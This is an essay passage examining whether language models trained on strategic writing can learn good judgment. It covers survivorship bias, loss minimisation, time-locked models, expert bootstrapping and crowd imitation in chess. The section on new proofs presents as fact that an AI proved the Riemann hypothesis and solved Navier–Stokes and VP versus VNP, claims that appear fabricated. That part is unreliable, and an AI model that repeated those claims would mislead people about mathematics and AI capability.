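Rosenzweig also explains why reading more doesn't help. Jim Collins and Jerry Porras avoided the mistake of looking only at winners in their book *Built to Last* (1994) by comparing 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones. They used more than 100 books and 3,000 documents, and concluded that the outstanding companies had strong cultures and ambitious goals. But many of those documents came from people who already knew which companies were doing well, and who would probably have credited any thriving company with a strong culture. Adding documents tends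 to average out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the documents share.

In the five years after the study ended, more than half of the 18 companies failed to match the stock market. This counts against the authors' claim to have found a lasting recipe. It doesn't prove that the book's principles were wrong, because, as Rosenzweig concedes, some decline was to be expected after such a good run.

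A language model trained on such writing will learn that visionary leaders succeed and reckless ones fail. That pattern holds in the text, but it doesn't help someone who has to make a decision, because the labels depend on the outcome. On the night of May 3, 1863, for example, nobody could know whether Grant would turn out to be visionary or reckless.

### Results that nobody sees

Survivorship and the halo effect both distort results that somebody knew. But even an honest and complete record can lack outcome information, meaning knowledge of what followed from a decision and ideally of what would have followed from the alternatives. For example, even a perfect archive of the Vicksburg campaign could not include the results of the joint advance with Banks, because it never took place.

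Comparing commanders who marched with commanders who waited is fair only if the record includes whatever they saw that influenced their choice, and much of that is never written down. Commanders tend to march when the enemy looks slow and the countryside looks rich, and to wait otherwise. If those who marched won more often, marching may have been the better choice, or they may have had easier situations.

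Some results are recorded, but separately from the decisions that led to them. Grant's May 3 request for wagons doesn't mention the surrender on July 4, but the campaign is famous and many histories connect the two. For an ordinary company, the plan may be in a consultant's slides and the result in an annual report six years later, as a write-off under another chief executive with no mention of the plan. There may be no text that connects the plan to its result, and next-token prediction doesn't require a model to connect them.

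### Many books about one campaign

Telling skill from luck takes many cases, even under simple conditions. If good commanders win 60 percent of their battles and ordinary ones 50 percent, and a commander is equally likely to be either, one victory raises the probability that he is good from 50 to about 55 percent. If he is good, we would need to see close to 150 battles on average to be 95 percent sure of it, which is more than any general fights.

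A model may be trained on thousands of accounts of Vicksburg, but they all describe one campaign with one result. If luck decided the campaign, every account describes a result that depended on luck. The repetition can also mislead a reader who judges a lesson's reliability by the number of accounts.

March and colleagues describe two ways organizations try to learn more from a short history. One is to examine a single event in much more detail, from many participants' viewpoints. An army that studies a lost battle this way also learns about its radios, maps and sergeants. The other is to add events that nearly happened or that people imagine, as when an airline investigates near-collisions or an army holds a war game. Strategic writing contains plenty of both, so a model has more to learn from than a list of victories and defeats. But March and colleagues warn that these methods do not guarantee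 valid knowledge. A near-collision can be evidence that flying is dangerous or that the safeguards work, and the outcome of an imagined battle depends on what its author believes would happen.

### Inquiries, losers and wars

Denrell studied companies, but records of war and politics may cover failure more fairly. A failed company's files often disappear with it, whereas a defeated army usually belongs to a state that survives and keeps archives, and whose leaders want to know whom to blame. Governments also investigate disasters at length. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War, for example, published 12 volumes in 2016. Since nearly every victory involves a defeated side, even a history of the winner has to include some failure.

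Defeated commanders also write about their campaigns. Joseph E. Johnston, Pemberton's superior during the Vicksburg campaign, published a memoir in 1874 in which he blamed Pemberton for the loss of the city. Pemberton wrote a reply, but it did not appear in print until 1999, more than a century after Grant's version.

This is a strong answer to the claim that failures go unrecorded, but other distortions remain. Governments seldom order an inquiry into a success, so the same careless planning may go unnoticed when it happens to work. If writers covered 90 percent of losses and 5 percent of gains, the bold strategy in the earlier example would average about −4.8 in the record, making it look worse than it is. In *Selection bias*, Farrell (2003) explains that a fair test in business needs both risk-takers and cautious people, with successes and failures in each group.

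Cautious people whose caution worked are probably the hardest of these to find in writing about war, because a crisis that a government quietly defuses gets little coverage, if anyone hears of it at all. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that people tend to write about what is unusual, so text contains too many unlikely events and too few ordinary ones. News coverage has the same slant. According to Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025), heart disease, cancer and diabetes get only a fraction of the attention that violent deaths do.

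Suppose writers cover 90 percent of bold strokes and 5 percent of cautious choices, whether or not they succeed. The record then gives the right average result for each strategy. But if the two are equally common in life, bold strokes appear 18 times as often in print. A model trained on this record and asked what a general does next will lean toward the bold stroke because it is described more often, regardless of what the model has learned about the results.

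### What a correction would need to know

People who expect imitation to work can reply that readers can correct for a bias they know about. *How Wrong Can You Get?* (2006) cites a case from the Second World War. Officers wanted to reinforce the parts of returning aircraft that had the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the parts with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come home.

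A reader can do the same for the bold strategy by dividing the number of written accounts of each outcome by the share of those cases that writers cover. The 180 recorded gains represent 180 / 0.9 = 200 real ones, and the 40 recorded losses represent 40 / 0.05 = 800, which gives the true average of −2. But the result depends heavily on the share of losses that writers cover. A reader who thought this share was 20 percent would infer only 200 losses and an average of +2.5, so the bold strategy would still look better than the cautious one. If writers covered no losses, this method could not estimate how many there were.

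Knowing how many cases are missing isn't always enough, since they may also differ from the ones that were written up. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) gives the general formula for companies:

p(X) = p(X | S = 1) P(S = 1) + p(X | S = 0) P(S = 0).

X is whatever we want to know about a company, such as its strategy and profits, and S is 1 if the company survived and 0 if it did not. A model trained on text about survivors learns something close to p(X | S = 1). Describing all companies would also require knowing what share survived and how X was distributed among those that did not.

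*Sample selection bias and Heckman models in strategic management research* (2015) reviews a method James Heckman developed, which economists and strategy scholars often use to correct for selection bias. The researcher estimates how likely each case was to enter the sample, then adjusts the results accordingly. This requires some information about the cases left out, and it works best with a factor that affects whether a case gets recorded but not how it turned out, such as a fire in an archive.

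Language models might correct for some reporting bias without being designed to. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colors of objects, which people seldom bother to write down. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate the bias in text, but in this test very large ones, such as GPT-3, overcame some of it. Today's models are far more capable and may do better still. But almost everyone knows the usual color of a banana, and enough people mention it for a model to learn it, whereas the failure rate of bold corporate strategies may not be written down anywhere.

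A model can't rely on human authors to have corrected for selection. *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015) reports an experiment in which anyone who understood selection could easily allow for it, yet essentially nobody did so fully. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people invested after seeing how others' investments had turned out, and there was again strong evidence that they neglected selection. Models are trained on Denrell and Rosenzweig too and can explain survivorship when asked, but applying the idea unprompted to a case that doesn't mention it is harder.

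*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a way to check for this in medicine. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show models only what was known at the start, and compare the predicted chances of success with the results. The trials would have to be recent enough that their results were not in the models' training data. Medicine suits this test because a public registry lists trials, including many that fail, so researchers know roughly what the journals leave out. Companies and general staffs keep no public list of the plans they have tried, let alone those they rejected.

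## What predicting strategic text can teach a model

Gaps and distortions in the record limit what a model can learn about which strategies work. How much judgment a model needs to predict that record well is a separate question. People who expect imitation to work often argue that the model needs a great deal, possibly more than the writers had.

### What earns the lowest loss

Pretraining pushes down the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model gets the lowest average by giving each continuation a probability equal to the share of writers who would choose it. Suppose 70 percent of authors who describe a position like Grant's at Grand Gulf go on to recommend waiting for help, and 30 percent recommend marching. If the model gives waiting a probability of w, its average loss on that choice is

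−0.7 ln w − 0.3 ln(1 − w).

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when w is 0.7. A model that gave marching 99 percent because marching was the better choice would have an average loss of 3.23, more than five times as much. The same holds for any number of continuations. If q_i is the share of writers who choose continuation i and p_i is the model's probability for it, the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i), which is zero only when p_i equals q_i for every continuation.

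Predicting what writers will say includes predicting their mistakes. In May 1863, Grant could not tell that his estimate of Pemberton's force was too low, but a model trained on later histories was trained on both his estimate and the true figure. It gets a lower loss by predicting the low number when it continues one of Grant's own estimates from the march, and the true number when it continues a modern history of the campaign. To predict both texts well, the model has to keep what Grant believed separate from what was true.

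### Why prediction can take more skill than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, builds on this difference in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting all the text on the internet keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Someone can write a line of this list by picking 83 and 97, multiplying them, and putting the answer, 8,051, first. A reader who has to predict what follows 8,051 must find its factors, which is harder. With large enough primes, finding the factors is hopeless, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it.

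Ordinary texts have the same property. A scientist reports what her instruments showed, and a journalist reports what happened that day, but a model has to assign the result a probability before reading it. Authors may also work on a passage for days, while a model has a fixed number of steps to predict each token. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She could make them when playing you, but that wouldn't mean she was as error-prone as you are.

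The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the argument with a historical example. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical model that has read only texts from before 1602 and must predict the journal of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that had found them would predict his next entry better, including on nights when Mars seems to move backward. Training would therefore strengthen whatever in the model helped it work out those laws.

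Some readers thought Yudkowsky's essay proved less than its title claims. One commenter accused him of defending the safe claim that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, then asserting the bolder one that GPTs are predictors and not imitators. A defender argued more modestly that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That is correct, and it refutes the common view that a model must stop at the level of the people who wrote its training text. But we can't infer from it how far a real model, with limited size and training, will get. Training on a log of coin tosses would also reward a model for predicting every toss, which no model will learn to do.

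### An order on one page and the result on the next

Histories of war seem well suited to this argument. A historian can quote a general's order and then report how the battle went without having to judge the plan. A model that reads the text in order has to predict the result before reaching it, and it will do better if it can tell from the terrain, the numbers and the order who is likely to win. Pretraining therefore includes some information about results. If Grant had lost his army, the penalty would have changed on the chapters that follow his sentence about moving without Banks, though not on the sentence itself.

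Nobody can foresee everything about a battle's result. In the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an online essay, Yudkowsky proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and then asking it to write papers with titles and dates from 2020. A critic replied that papers describe facts that earlier papers don't determine, such as the properties of a newly discovered bacterium. Another commenter recalled that Darwin saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly deduced that a moth with a long proboscis existed. Battles probably involve both predictable and unpredictable facts. A perceptive reader of the wartime papers might have guessed that Pemberton would be slow, but not that a particular courier would lose his way. The model still lowers its loss by getting the predictable part right.

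A model can often predict strategic text without any military judgment, though, because histories reveal outcomes in advance. A chapter called "The Fall of Vicksburg" leaves little to forecast, and an author who calls a general reckless on one page will probably report a defeat on the next. Developers also mix documents from every period, so a model may have been trained on many accounts of the surrender of Vicksburg before it reaches Grant's orders. As Luo, Shinnick and colleagues warn in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a modern model's apparent foresight may be memorized hindsight. Judgment helps most in predicting texts about obscure events by authors who didn't yet know the outcome, such as a series of letters from a forgotten campaign.

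Good judgment also reduces a model's loss very little compared with other things it could learn. Suppose a history runs to 100,000 tokens and describes 20 battles. A model that can't predict the winner gives each side 50 percent, for a loss of 0.69 per battle. A model with good judgment, which gives 80 percent to the side it favors and is right 80 percent of the time, has an average loss of 0.50. Over 20 battles, that reduces the loss by about 4. If the model's average loss is 2 per token, its total loss is 200,000, so the reduction is about one part in 50,000. Now suppose the author has a verbal habit that affects one token in 100. Learning it well enough to raise the probability of those tokens from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce the loss by about 470.

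Strategic documents are also a small part of models' training text. British parliamentary debates, for example, make up 0.36 percent of the text that Luo and colleagues collected for a model of the period before 1913, but most of the rest comes from books, which must include many memoirs and histories.

A model may still learn judgment from text. Large models learn a vast number of facts that each improve their predictions very little. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, such as an author's habits of phrasing, it can improve further only by learning harder ones. But we should expect it to learn style first, and it may still have most of the judgment to learn after that.

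A model can also improve its predictions without finding the underlying rule. Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment close to the Brahe example. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's mechanics. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. A note in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that models trained on orbits fail to apply Newtonian mechanics, and maintains only that nothing rules out such learning in principle. A model of strategy with the same weakness might have one rule of thumb for Napoleon's wars and another for corporate takeovers, and do badly in a situation that resembled neither.

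### When the model knows better than the author

Even if a model learns to judge campaigns better than the people it reads, pretraining still teaches it to write what they wrote. A model with good reason to think a junction with Banks would fail would still get the lowest loss by recommending it when writing as Halleck. Its better judgment would affect what it expected to happen next, but not the advice it wrote as Halleck.

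A user could try to get at that judgment by asking the model to forecast the result of each possible course and choosing the best. But a forecast of what follows a general's order depends partly on his having chosen to give it. Grant presumably ordered attacks when he saw something promising, so a model is right to expect good results from them. A novice who gave the same order because the forecast looked favorable would not have seen whatever Grant saw, so the forecast may not hold for him.

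The model may also never surpass the writers it imitates. The easiest way to predict what a competent general will write may be to learn how he reasons and repeat the steps, including any mistakes he makes regularly. A model that worked like this would end up with roughly the general's judgment. Imitation would then have transferred real skill, as its defenders mainly claim, but would not have produced the superior predictor that Yudkowsky describes.

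### The most common opinion

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the same special issue of *Strategy Science* as the 2026 debate among strategy scholars, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the way models learn. Training gives the most weight to frequent patterns, so models are best at expressing what people most often write about a subject. If 90 percent of texts credited *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10 percent to Christopher Marlowe, a model on its usual settings would almost always answer Shakespeare. The majority is right in that case, but models also tend to repeat popular errors, such as the belief that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand. The paper treats this as a fundamental limitation for strategy, where valuable insights are often ones that few people share.

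Much of the paper's evidence comes from experiments that McCoy and colleagues published in 2023. Models could decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher common online, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places, although the task is the same. They recalled the birthdays of very famous people 99 percent of the time and those of obscure people about 23 percent of the time. A strategist might therefore trust a model's account of Amazon more than its account of a small competitor. The models tested are several generations old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain, but text about small companies is still scarce.

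The argument doesn't show that pretraining erases unusual opinions. In the *Hamlet* example, a model with the lowest possible loss assigns Marlowe a 10 percent probability, and a much higher one after a sentence that introduces a believer in the Marlowe theory. The paper accepts that a model contains the full distribution of its training data. Minority views mostly disappear later, when a user or developer has the model give its most probable answer. Anyone can still ask for them, but has to know which ones are worth having.

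Nor is the most common answer always mediocre, because a majority vote can be right more often than most of the voters.

### The charge that models look backward

Teppo Felin makes a more radical objection in the debate that Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues published. He argues that every pattern in a language model, common or rare, comes from the past, whereas strategy requires causal reasoning about a future that nobody has yet described. He and Matthias Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on all the scientific text of its time. If someone asked it about Galileo, who was then defending the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun, the model would repeat the orthodox view that the theory was delusional.

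Felin also draws on two 2025 studies of investment. Bonelli found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools put more money into companies that resembled earlier successes, and were less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, enormous successes. Gius found that disagreement among the judges of startups was the best predictor of which ones would succeed. Both findings suggest that an average of past opinion can miss the best opportunities. But neither study tests what a language model learns from text, and a model can reproduce the disagreement among the people who wrote its training text as well as their average opinion.

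Felin's thought experiment is set only 32 years after the one about Brahe, but they reach opposite conclusions because the model has a different task in each. Felin asks the model for an opinion, and most learned opinion in 1633 was against Galileo. In the Brahe experiment, the model has to predict measurements, so a better theory would help it however few people believed that theory. The library of 1633 also contained Galileo's own books, so a model that predicted its text well could have written his defense as well as the case against him. Unfortunately, strategists leave behind far more opinions than measurements. An astronomer can add a reading to a journal of Mars every clear night, while a history of Vicksburg contains a handful of results mixed with hundreds of pages about why they happened.

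Felipe Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from the past. He thinks AI can reach new ideas by searching an enormous number of possibilities, by having several models propose and criticize plans, and by combining language models with other kinds of predictive model. He points out that airplanes fly without flapping their wings, and says AI doesn't have to think as people do. His reply is a good answer to the claim that AI can't do strategy, but a weaker defense of imitation, because each of his methods adds something to imitation. Csaszar expects language models to be components in larger systems, and thinks these systems will improve only if scholars find ways to verify strategic judgments.

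Karim Lakhani argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of aviation research and failure. He grants that the criticism of models' causal reasoning is technically correct but rejects the comparison with a perfect reasoner, since executives seldom reason perfectly either. In one study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of cavities and had a false-positive rate of about 31 percent. Lakhani is right that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, but Felin has a serious reply to the recombination argument. Nearly all possible combinations are useless, and he thinks a strategist needs a theory to judge which ones are worth trying.

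Jessica Hullman takes a position between them. She thinks models may be able to learn what predicts success in routine decisions with plenty of past data, such as marketing campaigns. For large decisions that depend on innovation, she is unsure what the correct answers in the training data would look like.

### Models that have read only old text

Felin's thought experiment can now be tried with real models. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text from before a chosen date. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about similar Polish-language models, the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Their developers trained them on 80 billion tokens. Felin writes that we can learn nothing useful about the future from such models beyond how their sources discussed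 it, but he doesn't report an experiment that shows this.

Researchers need special models for this purpose because a modern model can't reliably forget later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't remove what it learned about those events, especially when they are related to a question only through cause and effect.

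Several teams have published time-locked models since. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, from text published between 1700 and 1913. Both teams measured how much later history surprised their models. They gave the model a short description of an event and calculated

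surprise = −Σ ln p / (ln 2 × number of bytes),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the description and dividing by its length allows a fair comparison between long and short ones. Using nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times*, Levine and colleagues found that surprise rose after talkie's cutoff, particularly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. TypewriterLM showed a similar rise on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

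These results fit Felin's view but don't establish it. Some of the surprise must come from names and inventions that no amount of judgment could have predicted in 1930. The modern model was probably trained on text about all of the events, so its lack of surprise doesn't show foresight.

Other tests require a model to do something new. Levine and colleagues gave talkie example programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after talkie's training cutoff, and asked it to write more. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, for instance, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Similar models improved slowly but steadily with size.

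Zhang describes a harder test by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to see whether it would arrive at quantum theory or relativity. It mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics books, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a page for one of the pre-1900 models, describes a training process that ends with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, so this wasn't a test of imitation alone.

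Both successes and failures in these experiments are hard to interpret. Later knowledge leaks into the training text, which can make a model appear to foresee events. The 13-billion-parameter talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced a correct answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a volume that the library had dated by the year its long-running series began.

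These models may fail simply because they are weak. Luo and colleagues asked about events from before each model's cutoff. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for only 6.2 percent of them, and talkie did so for 34.5 percent. If a model can't recall most of the famous events from before its cutoff, its failure to invent relativity is weak evidence of what a much larger model could do.

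None of these tests requires a strategic choice. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen proposes using such models to simulate historical decision-making. For instance, a capable enough model with a 1913 cutoff could read the diplomatic telegrams of July 1914 and forecast what each government would do. Researchers could then compare its forecasts with those of the ambassadors who wrote the telegrams.

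### New proofs and what they imply

Mathematics provides much better evidence that models can go beyond what people have written. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, lists several problems that AI solved this autumn. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and solved VP versus VNP, a central problem about the limits of algebraic computation. *Mean Articulation Machines* attributes much of models' best mathematical work to recombining patterns rather than constructing new arguments. The proofs have made that judgment out of date, and they refute any general claim that a system trained on text can produce nothing new.

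They also support Lakhani's view of recombination. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, even though it drew on ideas from the existing literature.

However, we can't tell from the proofs how much of this ability came from imitation. The leading models also learn from rewards, which suit mathematics unusually well because a program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Lean could verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before human experts had understood it. Developers can therefore have a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. Breen (2026), who works with current models on historical problems, writes in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*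 that the most important question is whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Nobody can do this for most strategic plans.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind proposes a different limit in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). He grants that a language model could plausibly derive theorems from premises it already has, but argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain an observation. Einstein had very little data to generalize from when he developed general relativity, and he couldn't have deduced its premises, since deduction starts from premises. A commander who has to guess an enemy's intentions from a few scouts' reports faces a more modest version of the same problem.

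More recent work casts doubt on Zahavy's claim that models are structurally incapable of this. According to Humphries, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can research an open historical problem from beginning to end, forming its own hypotheses and making new discoveries. But a historian can check a hypothesis against existing documents, whereas Grant had to march to find out whether his guess about Pemberton was right.

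## How a copy can outperform the people it copies by cancelling their errors

A psychologist who reads the same patient's file twice may judge it differently the second time because she is tired or bored. A copy of her usual way of judging would leave that variation out, so it could be more accurate than she is, even if nobody had checked her judgments or the copy's against results. Psychologists found evidence of this decades before language models existed, and computer scientists have since found a similar effect in models that imitate whole crowds.

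### Formulas fitted to experts

A researcher describes many cases, such as patients or companies, by the same few numbers (called cues) and asks an expert to judge each case. She then finds the cue weights that best reproduce the expert's judgments, and can apply the resulting formula to new cases. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. It is a simple form of imitation, because she fits the formula only to the expert's judgments, not to what later happened.

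Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace proposed using such formulas to learn how experts judged corn. In 1963 Edward Bowman applied it to managers by fitting rules to their past decisions. He thought that managers had a sound policy but applied it erratically, so a company could do better by following the policy consistently. J. Scott Armstrong's review *Judgmental Bootstrapping* cites three studies in which such rules improved companies' production decisions.

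*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the best-known test. It used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who judged how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. A typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and a formula fitted to those ratings correlated at 0.31. According to Dawes, the formula did better than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases. The gain was small, because the best possible weights for the scores, which can be found only by using the diagnoses, would have reached 0.46. Copying therefore closed about a sixth of the gap.

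Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than copying a typical psychologist. The average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so the formula could improve little, and it lost some of what the psychologists knew.

Other studies mostly agree. In one that Dawes describes, graduate students predicted other students' grades, and the formula fitted to each graduate student's predictions was more accurate than that student. Armstrong counts 11 comparisons of forecasts, and the formulas did better than the people in eight and worse in one. Dawes knew of one exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers had to say which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent correctly, against 72 percent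 for their formulas. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios, refitted the formulas, and found that most of them were more accurate than the officers.

### What the formula loses

An equation from the 1960s shows when the copy should win. It comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as looking at the world through cues:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

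Here r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the actual outcomes. To find the other terms, a researcher fits two formulas to the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and one to predict the judgments.

- Re is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the outcomes. It is low when the cues reveal little about the result.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's formula and her judgments. It is high when she applies the same weights every time.
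- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when she gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if the patients she rates as more ill than her formula would also tend to be more ill than the outcome formula predicts.

A positive C means the expert knew something the formulas left out. It might be a fact that nobody recorded as a cue, or a combination of cues that a weighted sum can't express.

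The copy is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and the copy scores G·Re. Suppose that G is 0.7, Re is 0.6 and the expert's Rs is 0.8. If C is 0, the expert scores 0.34 and her copy scores 0.42. If C is 0.2, the expert scores 0.43, slightly more than her copy. The two scores are equal when C is 0.175.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these quantities for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) Across all the tasks, people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, while their formulas would have scored 0.64. But most of the people were novices. C averaged 0.17 among experts and 0.03 among novices, and the experts' formulas would have scored only slightly higher than the experts themselves, 0.51 compared with 0.49. C was also higher when people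 had to find or assess the cues themselves, as strategists nearly always do, than when the researcher supplied them.

These averages are rough. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' scores from the equation without testing the formulas on new cases, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews failed to correct for flaws such as measurement error. Correlations also treat large errors in either direction as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when an error in one direction would lose an army.

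A commander may depart from his usual rule because he is careless or because he has noticed something, and either lowers Rs in the equation. People who expect imitation to work think most such departures are carelessness, while skeptics think C is large. Only the outcomes of many comparable decisions could show who is right.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, argued that bootstrapping could be used even where outcomes were missing or vague, because it improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. The figures for experts suggest that the improvement may be close to zero for the people whose judgment is most worth copying.

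A language model should have an advantage over these formulas because it can learn complicated combinations of cues and has far more than 11 numbers to work with. For a language model, C would therefore depend mainly on tacit knowledge and on facts that nobody wrote down, such as whatever made Grant think Pemberton would be slow.

Copying also doesn't improve G. If an expert gives too much weight to the size of the enemy's army and too little to its supplies, her copy does the same, but more consistently.

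A copy's success doesn't prove that it has captured the expert's particular skill. Dawes found that adding three measures of applicants to a psychology program with equal weights gave a score that correlated 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated only 0.19 with those ratings, although he could compare only 23 of the 111 students. He concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it. Much of a copy's accuracy may therefore come from the choice of cues and from combining them consistently. Choosing the cues and putting numbers on them is a large part of a strategic decision such as whether to march on Vicksburg, but in Dawes's studies someone had already done that work.

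### Imitating a crowd

A language model learns from many people at once, which changes what imitation can do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern account. It defines a model as transcending its demonstrators, whom it calls experts, if the model's average score on some task is higher than that of the best demonstrator, a harder standard than the typical one.

Plain imitation provably can't meet this standard in the paper's setting, where every expert answers the same kinds of question equally often. Suppose two staff officers must choose among three roads, and the middle one is correct. One officer picks the middle road 45 percent of the time and the left road 55 percent. The other picks the middle road 45 percent of the time and the right-hand road 55 percent. A model that imitates both perfectly will give the middle road a probability of 45 percent and each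 of the others 27.5 percent. If it draws its answers with those probabilities, it will be correct 45 percent of the time, the same as each officer. In general, the model's score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score.

But the middle road now has the highest probability, which it didn't have for either officer. A model that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written τ. The model usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

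p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they were. At 0.1, the middle road's probability rises from 45 to nearly 99 percent. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer, so a low temperature acts as a vote among the people who wrote the training text. (If one answer has more than half the probability, it is a majority vote in the strict sense.)

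Zhang and colleagues also prove that this works with a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random. This resembles Bowman's picture of managers who have a good policy but apply it erratically.

### Models that learned from weak chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained three models to predict the text of games one character at a time, using games from Lichess, a chess website where the average rating is about 1500. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and the third from those up to 1500. The researchers gave the models neither the rules nor a board. The text included each game's result, but training didn't reward the models for winning.

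The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they had learned from, as expected from the proof. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, say that an earlier program, Maia 1, inspired the work. Maia 1 learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 and also played at about 1500.

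A lower temperature helped mainly by preventing blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move. They make these moves at different times, so most of them avoid the blunder in any given position.

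The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, the better players' remaining weaknesses come from things most of them don't understand, and a vote can't supply understanding that few of the voters have. The better players' moves were also less varied in positions that came up often, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

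If strategy works the same way, imitation should help most where the people being imitated are mediocre and careless. A model that imitates a thousand ordinary staff officers might perform as well as a good one, but a model that imitates excellent generals is less likely to outperform all of them. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

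The model usually can't take a literal vote after about the sixteenth move of a chess game, because most positions from then on appear only once in the data. It must instead treat similar positions alike, and trained models do tend to represent positions with similar prospects close together. No two campaigns are identical either, so a model can take a vote on Grant's decision only if it correctly identifies which other campaigns resemble his. Identifying similar cases is much easier in chess, where every game has the same board and rules.

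### When people write about what they know

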